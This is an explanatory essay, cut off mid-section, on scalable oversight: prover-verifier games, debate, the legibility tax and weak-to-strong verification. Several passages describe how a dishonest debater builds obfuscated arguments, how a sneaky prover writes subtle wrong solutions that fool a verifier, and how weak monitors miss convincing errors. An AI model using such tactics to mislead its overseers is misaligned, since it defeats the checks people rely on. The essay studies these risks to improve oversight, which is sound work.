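# When making AI outputs easier for a weak overseer to check changes the solution, not just the presentation

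## Explaining a solution and choosing one that can be explained

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes scalable oversight as the branch of AI safety research that studies how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The overseer, which may be a person or a smaller model, has to judge work it could not reliably have produced itself, such as a long proof or a large program. Developers can make the stronger system's output easier to check, either by having the system explain a solution it has already chosen or by training it to choose solutions that are easy to explain. Both methods give the overseer something clearer to read, but the second can also change which solution people end up using.

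Sorting a list shows the difference. Timsort, a sorting program that Tim Peters wrote in 2002 for the Python language, is fast but hard to follow. It finds stretches of the list that are already in order, keeps them on a stack, and merges them under rules about their relative lengths. One version in C takes 732 lines, leaving out blank lines and comments. Insertion sort does the same job in about five lines. It takes each item in turn and slides it back until it sits in the right place. A reader can check that in a minute or two, but insertion sort is much slower on long lists. For a million items, with each program in its own worst case, insertion sort makes about 500 billion comparisons and Timsort makes a few tens of millions.

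Suppose an AI model writes a sorting algorithm like Timsort that the reviewer cannot follow. Adding comments changes only the presentation, because the computer still runs the same instructions. Training the model until it writes insertion sort instead changes the solution, so the reviewer can understand the code but users get a slower program.

This training is usually reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an update makes the highly rewarded kind more likely. The process does not necessarily preserve qualities that the score leaves out. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that assembled sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. Its reward combined correctness on test lists with either program length or running time,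 and did not include readability. When the researchers rewarded short programs, AlphaDev's routine for lists of up to five items took 63 instructions, compared with 115 for the human benchmark.

In one single-line shortcut, AlphaDev's routine takes the smaller of two values, A and B, where the standard routine takes the smallest of A, B and C. This is correct because an earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C, but a reader who didn't know that could easily mistake the line for a bug. A comment stating the earlier guarantee would prevent the confusion and keep the shortcut. Putting C back into the comparison would also prevent it, but would add an instruction.

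A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, the working that comes before its final answer. Under an outcome reward, only the final result is scored, so the chain of thought affects the score only by leading to that result. Process supervision also rewards the steps or the plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples training for shorter reasoning, for valid steps or for a certain style. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as in effect a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. On that description, a developer who starts rewarding readable reasoning changes the search, and the answers may change too.

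### Three layers and a test

An output can be divided into three layers. The *solution* is what people rely on once they have accepted the work, such as an answer, a program or a plan. The *derivation* is the reasoning that supports the solution, and one solution can have several. The *presentation* is the wording, order and detail in which the overseer sees a given solution and derivation. For example, one derivation of 17 × 24 = 408 adds 340 and 68, and another subtracts 72 from 480. A model could present either derivation in one line or in a detailed paragraph, and the solution would still be 408.

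Whether a method for making outputs easier to check can change the solution depends on what its designers held fixed while optimizing checkability. Adding comments to a program leaves the program itself unchanged. In the reviews that Zhang and colleagues study, a person questions a model about a claim, and the claim stays the same throughout. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, fix one model's answer and train a second model, a translator, to rewrite the working around it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, held none of these fixed. They trained a single model both to be correct and to convince a smaller one. It ended up less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss they call the legibility tax.

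Whether the derivation is part of the solution depends on what the solution is for. Someone who needs the product of 17 and 24 needs only a number, and can replace the working with better working at no loss. A teacher marking a pupil's method needs the working itself. Code and plans usually have no separate derivation to replace, since the overseer checks the same object that will be executed. Kirchner and colleagues introduce the legibility problem with an efficient and cryptic sorting program, but their experiments use grade-school mathematics, where the answer is a number. A second model could replace an obscure derivation in the mathematics without changing the answer, whereas for the sorting program it could add annotations or write another program.

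Annotating a program doesn't ensure that the program does what the annotation says, as Timsort illustrates. Timsort's stack rules came with a clear written account, and following them keeps the stack within the memory set aside for it. In 2015 a team of researchers, using software that checks programs against formal specifications, found that the standard implementation enforced the rules only at the top of the stack. Certain very long lists could break the rules further down, and in Java they crashed the program. The problem had gone unnoticed since the early 2000s. A reviewer who approved the program because the account of the rules made sense would have missed the bug.

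A derivation that supports an answer also need not be the reasoning that produced it. Zhang and colleagues make this point about explanations from language models in general, and Kirchner and colleagues' notion of legibility reflects it by concerning only whether a reader can verify the solution, not how the model reached it. This hardly matters for a sum, because valid working supports 408 however it was produced. But a monitor reads the chain of thought to learn why the model acted as it did, so it needs faithful reasoning, meaning written reasoning that reflects what actually produced the answer. Working composed afterwards would help someone check the sum but could mislead someone looking for signs of cheating.

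### Robots that move and plan for an observer

Roboticists faced the same choice before modern language models existed. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines a motion as predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect that motion, and as legible if an observer who sees the motion can work out the goal. When a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups that stand close together, the direct path is the predictable one, but for much of its length it could lead to either cup. Swinging out to the left reveals the goal earlier but makes the path longer. The paper's experiments confirmed the prediction that the two properties can conflict.

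*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), a companion paper, presents an algorithm that deliberately departs from the expected path, with a bound on how far it may go. Tests with novice users supported both the departure and the bound. Motion became more legible within the bound, but beyond it users found the motion confusing and were less confident that they knew the robot's goal. The designers kept the goal fixed and changed the path rather than explaining an existing one. Whether that changed the solution depends again on the use, since the path matters to someone paying for the robot's time but not to someone who only wants the cup.

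"Legible" in robotics therefore refers to intent, while in the work on language models it refers to how easily a reader can follow an output and spot its errors. Planning research has a third word, *explicable*. In the taxonomy in *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a plan is explicable to the degree that it matches what the observer expects, given a known goal. The paper's example is a robot on a grid that takes a roundabout route because its protruding arm might hit a wall. An observer who does not know about the arm sees a needless detour.

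The robot's designers can respond in two ways. They can keep the route and have the robot tell the observer about the arm. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation this way, as a set of corrections to the observer's understanding of the task that make the robot's plan the best one by the observer's own understanding too. The designers can instead have the robot take the route the observer expects, if the robot is able to follow it.

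Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, put both options into one optimization problem. The planner looks for a plan and an explanation that together minimize

length of the explanation + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the cheapest plan)

on the condition that the robot can execute the plan and that the plan is optimal in the observer's corrected picture. The length counts the corrections the observer has to absorb. The number α, which the designer sets, expresses how much a detour hurts compared with one more correction. A high α yields the robot's best plan with a full explanation. At zero, the planner picks whatever plan needs the least explaining, whatever it costs.

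In their demonstration, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows on an old map. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects. When α is high, the robot goes through a gap where a wall has collapsed and has to report three changes to the map. When α is low, it clears rubble from another corridor, which takes more effort, and reports only that the expected route is blocked. Even the most explicable plan needs that one correction, because the commander's expected plan is impossible.

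The researchers also ran a study in which 27 people judged routes on a series of maps. On average, the robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, the compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one, and the plans the observer would have expected cost 16 and needed none. These averages come from different sets of maps, so the near tripling of cost is only a rough guide, but they can illustrate the formula. If they described three options in a single problem, the optimal plan would be best when α is above 0.5, the expected plan when α is below about 0.13, and the compromise plan in between.

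The formula's designers acknowledge that it leaves out the observer's effort. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already optimal on their own map. The researchers attribute this partly to a scoring scheme that rewarded caution and partly to people being imperfect planners. This work also differs from oversight because an explicable plan agrees with what the observer already believes, even if those beliefs are wrong. The commander's map was out of date, so a plan could match it, raise no questions and still be bad.

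### What makes an output checkable

Oversight needs a standard that refers to the truth as well as to the overseer's expectations. Researchers take one from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states it for yes-or-no questions. The verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it when the right answer is yes, and *sound* if no prover can convince it when the right answer is no. In one example, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends a pair of coordinates, and the verifier looks at that spot. If there is a plus, the right coordinates let the verifier confirm it without searching the whole image. If there is none, no coordinates will convince the verifier.

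Neither condition is much use alone, because a verifier can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. In oversight, an output is checkable when the overseer accepts it if it is correct and rejects it if it is incorrect, even if another model has optimized the incorrect version to be convincing. Checkability in this sense depends on both the output and the overseer, since a student may be unable to check a proof that a specialist can.

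Kirchner and colleagues define completeness so that it also requires the model to produce correct solutions. Kim and Lee drop that requirement because a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs on others. Their definition is more useful here because it lets us ask whether a model trades accuracy for checkability. If correctness were part of the definition, a model that became less accurate would automatically count as less checkable.

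Real overseers only approximate these conditions, and how closely depends on the checks available to them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organizer tests one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J, regardless of how the model defends it. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, one check catches the fault one time in a hundred, and 300 independent checks miss it about one time in twenty. More checks improve soundness but can reduce completeness, because each one gives a correct schedule another chance to fail if the person checking makes a mistake or the model answers a fair question badly.

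The organizer could also ask for a different schedule, such as one that keeps every speaker in the same room all day. That schedule would be quicker to check, and it might or might not be worse for the audience. Changing the solution isn't necessarily a fault. Timsort itself uses insertion sort for lists of up to 63 items, so a team that only sorts lists that short could switch to insertion sort and lose almost nothing. Insertion sort also has no stack to overflow. The shortest list that could crash the Java version of Timsort has about 67 million items. Insertion sort would sort that list correctly, but it could take as many as two quadrillion comparisons.

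## Theory: when easier checking requires a different solution

Training a model to be checkable selects solutions both for how good they are and for how likely the overseer is to accept them. A simple example with invented numbers shows when the likelihood of acceptance changes which solution is chosen. Suppose an AI system could submit any one of four programs to a reviewer. Each program has some value to its users if the reviewer accepts it and none otherwise.

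| Program | Value if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| B | 92 | 0.90 | 82.8 |
| C | 80 | 0.99 | 79.2 |
| D (wrong but convincing) | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

A developer who cared only about value would choose A. But the reviewer accepts A only half the time, so it delivers 50 on average, compared with 82.8 for B. A developer who maximizes value times acceptance therefore chooses B. Users get a program worth 92 instead of 100, and this loss of 8 in the model corresponds to the legibility tax.

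Suppose that A comes with a better explanation, which raises its chance of acceptance to 0.85. A then delivers 85, which is more than B delivers, and the loss vanishes, although the program is the same as before. The explanation only has to raise A's chance above 0.828, not to B's level. But if writing it used up more than 2.2 units of value, B would again deliver more.

Both calculations assume that the developer knows what each program is worth, which is realistic for training problems with an answer key. For a plan or a large program that nobody can grade independently, the reviewer's verdict may be the only signal. Acceptance alone ranks the programs C, D, B, A, which places the worthless program, D, above the two best. If training made D slightly more convincing, so that reviewers accepted it 99.5 percent of the time, it would overtake C as well.

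When the developer does know the values, there is a limit to how much value can be lost by favoring solutions that are easier to check. If the best solution has value V and chance p of being accepted, the winning solution must score at least V × p. Since its chance of acceptance can't exceed 1, the winner must be worth at least V × p, and the loss can't exceed V × (1 − p). For A, that limit is 50 without the better explanation and 15 with it. Any other candidate also sets a limit on the loss. If a program worth 98 has a 0.99 chance of acceptance, the winner is worth at least 97.02, and the loss is below 3.

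Requiring outputs to be easy to check therefore loses little quality whenever some output is both nearly the best and nearly certain to be accepted. That output could be a different solution, which is more likely when many solutions are about equally good, or the best solution itself, if the system can easily convert it into a form the overseer can check.

### When many solutions are nearly as good

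Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued that good, readable solutions are common. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The solution in her case is the model itself, which predicts an outcome from a table of facts. She argues that when the stakes are high, developers should replace an opaque model with one that people can read instead of trying to explain the opaque one.

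Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 inputs. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar error rates. The short list is also harder to misapply because it has fewer inputs to mistype. If clerks mistype one input in a hundred, about 73 percent of 130-input forms will contain a mistake.

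COMPAS is a weaker test than it first appears, since it is opaque mainly because the company keeps it secret. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could read the model if it were published. Her work on electrical failures in New York City bears more directly on complexity. On a fixed dataset, simple and complex algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing those improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

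Rudin explains such cases with the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Limited data often can't distinguish between these models. If the set is large and its members make varied predictions, some of them are probably close to a simpler function, so the set probably contains a simple model too. With the numbers above, there would be dozens of programs worth 98 or 99, and the reviewer could follow at least one of them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that such a model exists under certain assumptions. Without those assumptions, a simple model is only likely to exist, and Rudin accepts that some applications may need a black box, though she had not met one.

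Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show why requiring interpretability can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it about the same. They treat the requirement as a constraint that shrinks the set of models a learner may choose from. The best model in the smaller set can't beat the best in the larger one. However, a learner with little data often misses the best model in a large set because it fits accidents of the sample, and it may get closer to the best model in a small set. The net effect on accuracy depends on which of these two effects is larger.

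The measured loss in performance also depends on which interpretable models researchers try. *XNNTab* (2025) compares opaque and interpretable models on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, the best opaque model scored 0.638. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.224, a decision tree scored 0.448, and the paper's own interpretable neural network scored 0.634. The loss was therefore 0.414, 0.190 or 0.004, depending on the interpretable model used. On another dataset, even the best interpretable model scored 0.064 below the best opaque one.

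Rudin has since narrowed the claim. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Two people with the same age and record may behave differently after release, so no model can predict perfectly and many do about equally well. Noise also pushes analysts toward simpler classes of model, because complex ones generalize badly from noisy data. In tests on 19 datasets, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found that good models make up a larger share of the simpler classes. Rudin says the effect may be weaker for problems without noise, such as recognizing a chair in a picture. She counts computer vision and language among these problems, and very complex neural networks dominate in both.

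Her argument is therefore weakest for much of the work that scalable oversight is meant to cover, such as proofs, which are either valid or not, and programs, which either meet their specification or don't. Such tasks can still have many correct solutions. Many different programs can sort a list, for example, and the readable ones aren't necessarily fast, as insertion sort and Timsort show.

Even when an equally accurate readable solution exists, a learner may be unable to find it. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with formulas made of three lists of conditions, where the formula is true if every condition on at least one list holds. People can read such a formula easily, but if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient procedure can reliably learn one from examples and write it in that form. Learning becomes feasible if the procedure may write the same rule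 as one long list, which is hard to read. Each entry in that list requires at least one of three basic facts to hold, and with 20 yes-or-no variables, the procedure has up to 64,000 possible entries to consider.

### Proofs that exist and proofs the solver can find

The other way to keep the overhead low is to use a conversion that requires little computation. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, helps identify when this is possible. A *certificate* is extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer with much less work than it takes to find the answer. A *certifying algorithm* outputs a certificate with every answer.

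The extended form of Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors is a simple case. Given 1071 and 462, it returns the answer 21 together with the numbers −3 and 7. A checker confirms that 21 divides both inputs and that −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both inputs must also divide the left side of that equation, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger. The checker doesn't need to know how Euclid's method works, and would catch a wrong answer caused by a bug in the program, which the written account of Timsort's rules did not do. The extended method gives the same answer as the basic one, adds little computation, and lets a careful reviewer accept every correct result.

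For other problems, a short certificate exists but the solver can't produce it. Given a factor of a number, anyone can confirm with one division that the number is not prime. But nobody has published an efficient way to factor the product of two large primes, each hundreds of digits long, on an ordinary computer. A solver can still show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, by a theorem of Fermat's, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, and the calculation doesn't produce the factors 7 and 13.

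The solution "not prime" thus has two derivations. A reviewer who knows only long division needs the factors, which the solver can't supply for a large number, but one who accepts Fermat's theorem can check the remainder instead. The solver can defend a true answer only if it can find a derivation that the overseer can follow.

Interactive proofs extend certificates to conversations between a prover and a verifier. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest computing time can check any computation that fits in a modest amount of memory, even if the computation runs for an exponentially long time. The theorem guarantees that a convincing conversation exists, but it gives the honest prover unlimited computing power. A real model that has found the right answer may still be unable to carry out its side of the conversation. Later work on *doubly-efficient* proofs partly solves this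 problem by also limiting how much computation the honest prover needs.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that oversight adds a further difficulty, because the classical theorems apply to precisely defined computations and fail when some steps require a person's judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite a proof that no interactive proof with a single prover can efficiently cover every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all. They then construct proofs for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments change. If a result holds despite errors in 1 percent of 10,000 judgments, the verifier has to check on the order of a hundred.

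The robustness condition is hard to meet. Chen and colleagues motivate their work with a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one bad clause makes a 1,000-clause contract unacceptable, changing the judgment on one clause can change the verdict. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority view. With five people per clause, one careless reader can't change the verdict alone, but three wrong answers out of 5,000 still can if they all concern the same clause.

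### Which answers a debater can defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. A second model looks for flaws in the first model's argument, so that the human judge can decide by examining a small part of it. In the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, one model writes out its whole argument, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this way with little more computation than the argument takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the argument.

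People's judgments vary, so the paper also treats the judge's answers as random. In its example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out after estimating a 75 percent chance that a person would find a serious flaw in it. If the other model objects, human raters look at that study, and the first model wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw. The guarantee depends on a number K, which measures how strongly small shifts in people's answers can move the final result. The human work grows with K², so for an argument of T steps, the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. Even at K = 1, settling one disputed step with the constants printed in the protocol would take on the order of ten million human answers. The theorem describes how the work scales, but a practical system would need a procedure that requires far fewer human answers.

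All of this requires the model to write an argument in which a person could judge every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable system might do computations for which no such argument of manageable length exists. The system could then give a correct answer and still lose, which in the selection model corresponds to A having a near-zero chance of acceptance.

Debaters could avoid writing everything out by dividing a claim into subclaims, picking one to dispute, dividing that one again, and continuing until a person can settle what is left. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a serious problem with this method, found in trials with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build what the paper calls an *obfuscated argument*, which both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. To build one, the debater repeatedly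 picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, that is probably true if the answer being defended is right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the argument almost certainly contains false subclaims, but nobody knows which ones.

The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge has little basis for telling the two cases apart. In Barnes and Christiano's physics questions, honest arguments ran to about 30 claims with less than half of the argument tree filled in, and the honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99 percent confident about a single claim. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checking to find a single flaw, or if a few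 flaws would not undermine it.

Experts are confident of many things they could not prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence comes from experience and from concepts the layperson lacks. Barnes and Christiano expect the same to be true of trained models. An honest debater may then have to construct a different argument from the reasoning that led to its answer. If it can't, the judge must either reject some true answers or accept arguments that a dishonest debater could imitate.

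*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that, by design, rejects some true answers. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and gains only if it is right. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither model knows which, the estimator can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. The prover therefore gains little, and the estimator no longer has to find the flaw to win.

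An honest prover can rely on this protocol only if its argument is *stable*. The paper's July 2026 revision defines this as follows, correcting an error in an earlier version. The prover splits a claim into q yes-or-no subclaims, and a fixed rule M turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. Let z be the list of correct answers. Replace it with a random list z′ in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most ε, where the errors may be related to one another in any way. The split is ρ-stable at that claim if, for every ε above zero and every such random list,

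probability that M(z′) differs from M(z) ≤ ρ × ε.

A debate is ρ-stable with a given prover only if this holds at every claim that might come up when that prover does the splitting.

If eight of twelve drug trials favor a drug, the claim that most of them do becomes false when two of the eight are overturned. If two of the eight, chosen at random, are wrong, each of the eight has a one in four chance of being wrong, but the claim is certain to be false. This is the worst case, and it gives ρ = 4. In a proof with twelve steps, all of them necessary, a single wrong step makes the proof fail. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has a one in twelve chance of being wrong, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ = 12.

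No split into twelve subclaims can have a ρ above 12, because the chance that any of the twelve answers is wrong is at most 12 × ε. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and it affects how many debates are needed before training gives a useful signal. That number grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, it is about 64 for claims like the one about drug trials and 1,728 for claims like the proof, ignoring constant factors. The proven limit on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, which is about 69 billion for twelve subclaims, so a workable debate would have to split claims into fewer parts.

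The condition always limits the arguments a prover can use, and sometimes limits the answers too. Someone could argue that a large number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains one. This argument is unstable even if the number is prime, since a single factor anywhere would refute it. An honest prover can switch to a more stable argument if it can find one, which changes the derivation but not the answer. If every argument it can find is too unstable for the ρ the designers chose, it loses even though its answer is true. On an open-ended task such as planning, training would then favor plans that rest on many independent pieces of evidence over plans that depend on a long chain of exact steps, even when the chain is sound. The paper suggests sending mathematical subclaims to a formal proof checker, which would remove some of the longest chains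 from the debate.

An estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average whether or not the prover's argument is stable, so instability reduces usefulness but not safety. However, this result shows only that such an estimator exists. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, a procedure that the paper says "cannot be run" because finding the true answers would take exponential computing power. The paper's further result, that the prover answers correctly almost all the time, holds once both models have settled into strategies close to the best available. The prover-verifier games of Anil and colleagues have similar guarantees. Whether ordinary training leads models to such strategies and how often real arguments are stable are empirical questions. The proofs also treat human judgment as the standard of truth, so a mistake that judges make consistently would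 count as correct.

### Sending hard cases to a costlier check

A developer can also keep the same solution and add better checking for cases where the usual overseer is unsure. Suppose every program the reviewer would have turned down now goes to an expert who always recognizes good work, and each referral subtracts 10 units from the value delivered. A is worth 100 units and needs the expert half the time, so it delivers 95 on average. B is worth 92 and needs the expert one time in ten, so it delivers 91. A delivers more than B as long as each referral subtracts less than 20 units.

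Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when to refer a response from a weak verifier to a strong one. The weak verifier, such as another model, gives each response a score between 0 and 1. The strong verifier, such as a human expert or a real-world test, is reliable but expensive. If the scores are *calibrated*, meaning for example that 70 percent of responses scored 0.7 are correct, the best policy has two thresholds. The system rejects responses below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the strong verifier.

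The thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. For example, suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a strong check, 10 to wrongly accepting a response and 4 to wrongly rejecting one. Accepting a response with score w then has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − w), and rejecting it has an expected loss of 4 × w. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when w is above 0.9, rejecting when w is below 0.25, and the strong check in between. To avoid many strong checks, the weak verifier has to be *sharp* as well as calibrated, which means that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. A verifier that gave every response a score of 0.5 could be perfectly calibrated, but the system would have to refer every response to the strong check.

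Kiyani and colleagues tested an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. On small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposed one digit at a time, the model solved 44.2 percent of the puzzles when the strong verifier checked every step, which took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. It solved 33.6 percent with the weak verifier alone, and 43.1 percent with the algorithm, which used 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. On the hardest mathematics problems, the weak scores were less decisive and the algorithm saved fewer checks. The model solved 60 percent of these problems with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent with 2.8.

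Program D is still a risk under any such policy, because the reviewer is confident about it and would not refer it. The algorithm guards against this by also sending a small random share of the confident cases to the strong verifier. Without these audits, it would never learn that the weak verifier was approving bad work. The experiments did not train the model to raise its scores from the weak verifier. If a developer did that and convincing errors became common, the audits should raise the acceptance threshold, and more work would go to the strong verifier.

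The developer sets a limit on the share of incorrect responses that the algorithm accepts, and the algorithm provably stays close to that limit over a long run. Kiyani and colleagues point out that the limit applies to the average over all responses. A system could stay within a 15 percent limit overall while accepting most of the wrong answers to one rare kind of question.

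## Experiments that train one model to be both correct and checkable

A classical interactive proof uses a checking procedure designed in advance. Most language model tasks have no such procedure, so Anil and colleagues tested whether two neural networks could learn one by playing a prover-verifier game. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. When the correct answer is yes, both networks gain from cooperating. When it is no, the prover gains only by misleading the verifier, so the verifier does best to rely on messages it can check.

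The result depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn which messages tend to accompany each answer, so the prover does best to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule such as the coordinate check in the plus-sign example, so the prover does best to send the right coordinates whenever there is a plus. Anil and colleagues proved that, when the verifier commits before seeing the question and the prover responds, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy.

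The researchers tested the game on small images that contained either a red or a blue plus sign, with a verifier that could see only part of each image. After training, they froze the verifier and optimized messages to fool it, which almost never worked. The same attack fooled a verifier trained with an always-cooperative prover every time. Accuracy during training would not have revealed the difference, because a verifier can score well by recognizing a quirk in its partner's messages without checking anything.

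### From yes-or-no answers to worked solutions

Kirchner and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, adapted the game to grade-school word problems. Their prover writes a solution z to a problem x, including the working and a final answer, and the verifier gives it a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. Let c(x, z) equal 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. A prover π from a family of models H is checkable by the verifier v under two conditions:

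- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in H and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Soundness requires the verifier to withstand only provers in H, not every possible text, because the researchers wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a given size, design and training method.

The paper's version of the game gives the prover two roles. In the *helpful* role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the *sneaky* role it should write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. Theorem 1 assumes that any solution that fits the role earns the prover more reward than any that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, a higher verifier score earns more. It also assumes that H contains every possible fixed assignment of solutions to problems, and that each problem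 has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. Under these assumptions, if the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

The proof depends on whether any player could do better by changing strategy. If both conditions hold, none can, because the verifier makes no errors, the helpful prover already earns the maximum, and the sneaky prover can't raise any wrong solution above a score of zero. If soundness fails, some wrong solution scores above zero. The sneaky prover would gain by submitting it, and the verifier would then do better with a rule that rejects it. If the helpful prover gets a problem wrong, it would gain by switching to a correct solution.

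At this equilibrium, the helpful prover answers every problem correctly, so the theorem predicts no legibility tax. A tax in an experiment must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as the limits of real models or training that stops short of equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't match the assumptions exactly and that training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

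The proof also assumes that a verifier that makes no errors exists. Such a verifier could know all the answers and ignore the working, in which case a bare number would count as a checkable solution. The theorem therefore doesn't ensure that solutions are readable. In the experiments, the pressure toward readable working had to come from using a verifier too weak to solve the problems reliably by itself.

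### How the training worked

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, lightly trained on mathematics, including human-written derivations. In the main runs, the verifier's pretraining, or initial training on text, used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. The team added 100,000 synthetic problems to the dataset and gave each model a different half of the problems.

In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a pool of solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning then trained the prover against that verifier. The same prover model played both the helpful and the sneaky role. The researchers assigned the role at random through the prompt, and for the sneaky role they asked for a subtle flaw that would change the answer. In the next round, both models started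 again from their initial weights, and only the pool of solutions changed, which now included the errors that the previous verifier had missed.

The reward that worked best departs from the theorem's assumptions. For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1. A solution above the average gets the difference as its reward if it fits the role, and the negative of the difference if it doesn't. The scores in the following batch are invented.

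| Final answer | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the helpful role, the correct but unconvincing solution in the third row earns less reward than the wrong but mildly convincing one in the second. The researchers did this deliberately because they wanted to prioritize convincing the verifier over fitting the role. As a result, training could favor a wrong answer over a right one even though the answer key was available, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

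They also tested a reward that follows the theorem more closely, with a fixed penalty for any solution that doesn't fit the prover's role. Helpful and sneaky solutions then differed so much in style that a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the styles instead of checking the mathematics. The sneaky prover did not consistently need more training to fool the verifier in later rounds. The team did not test these solutions on people.

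### Accuracy and human readers

For comparison, the team trained the same prover only for correctness, using an outcome reward. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

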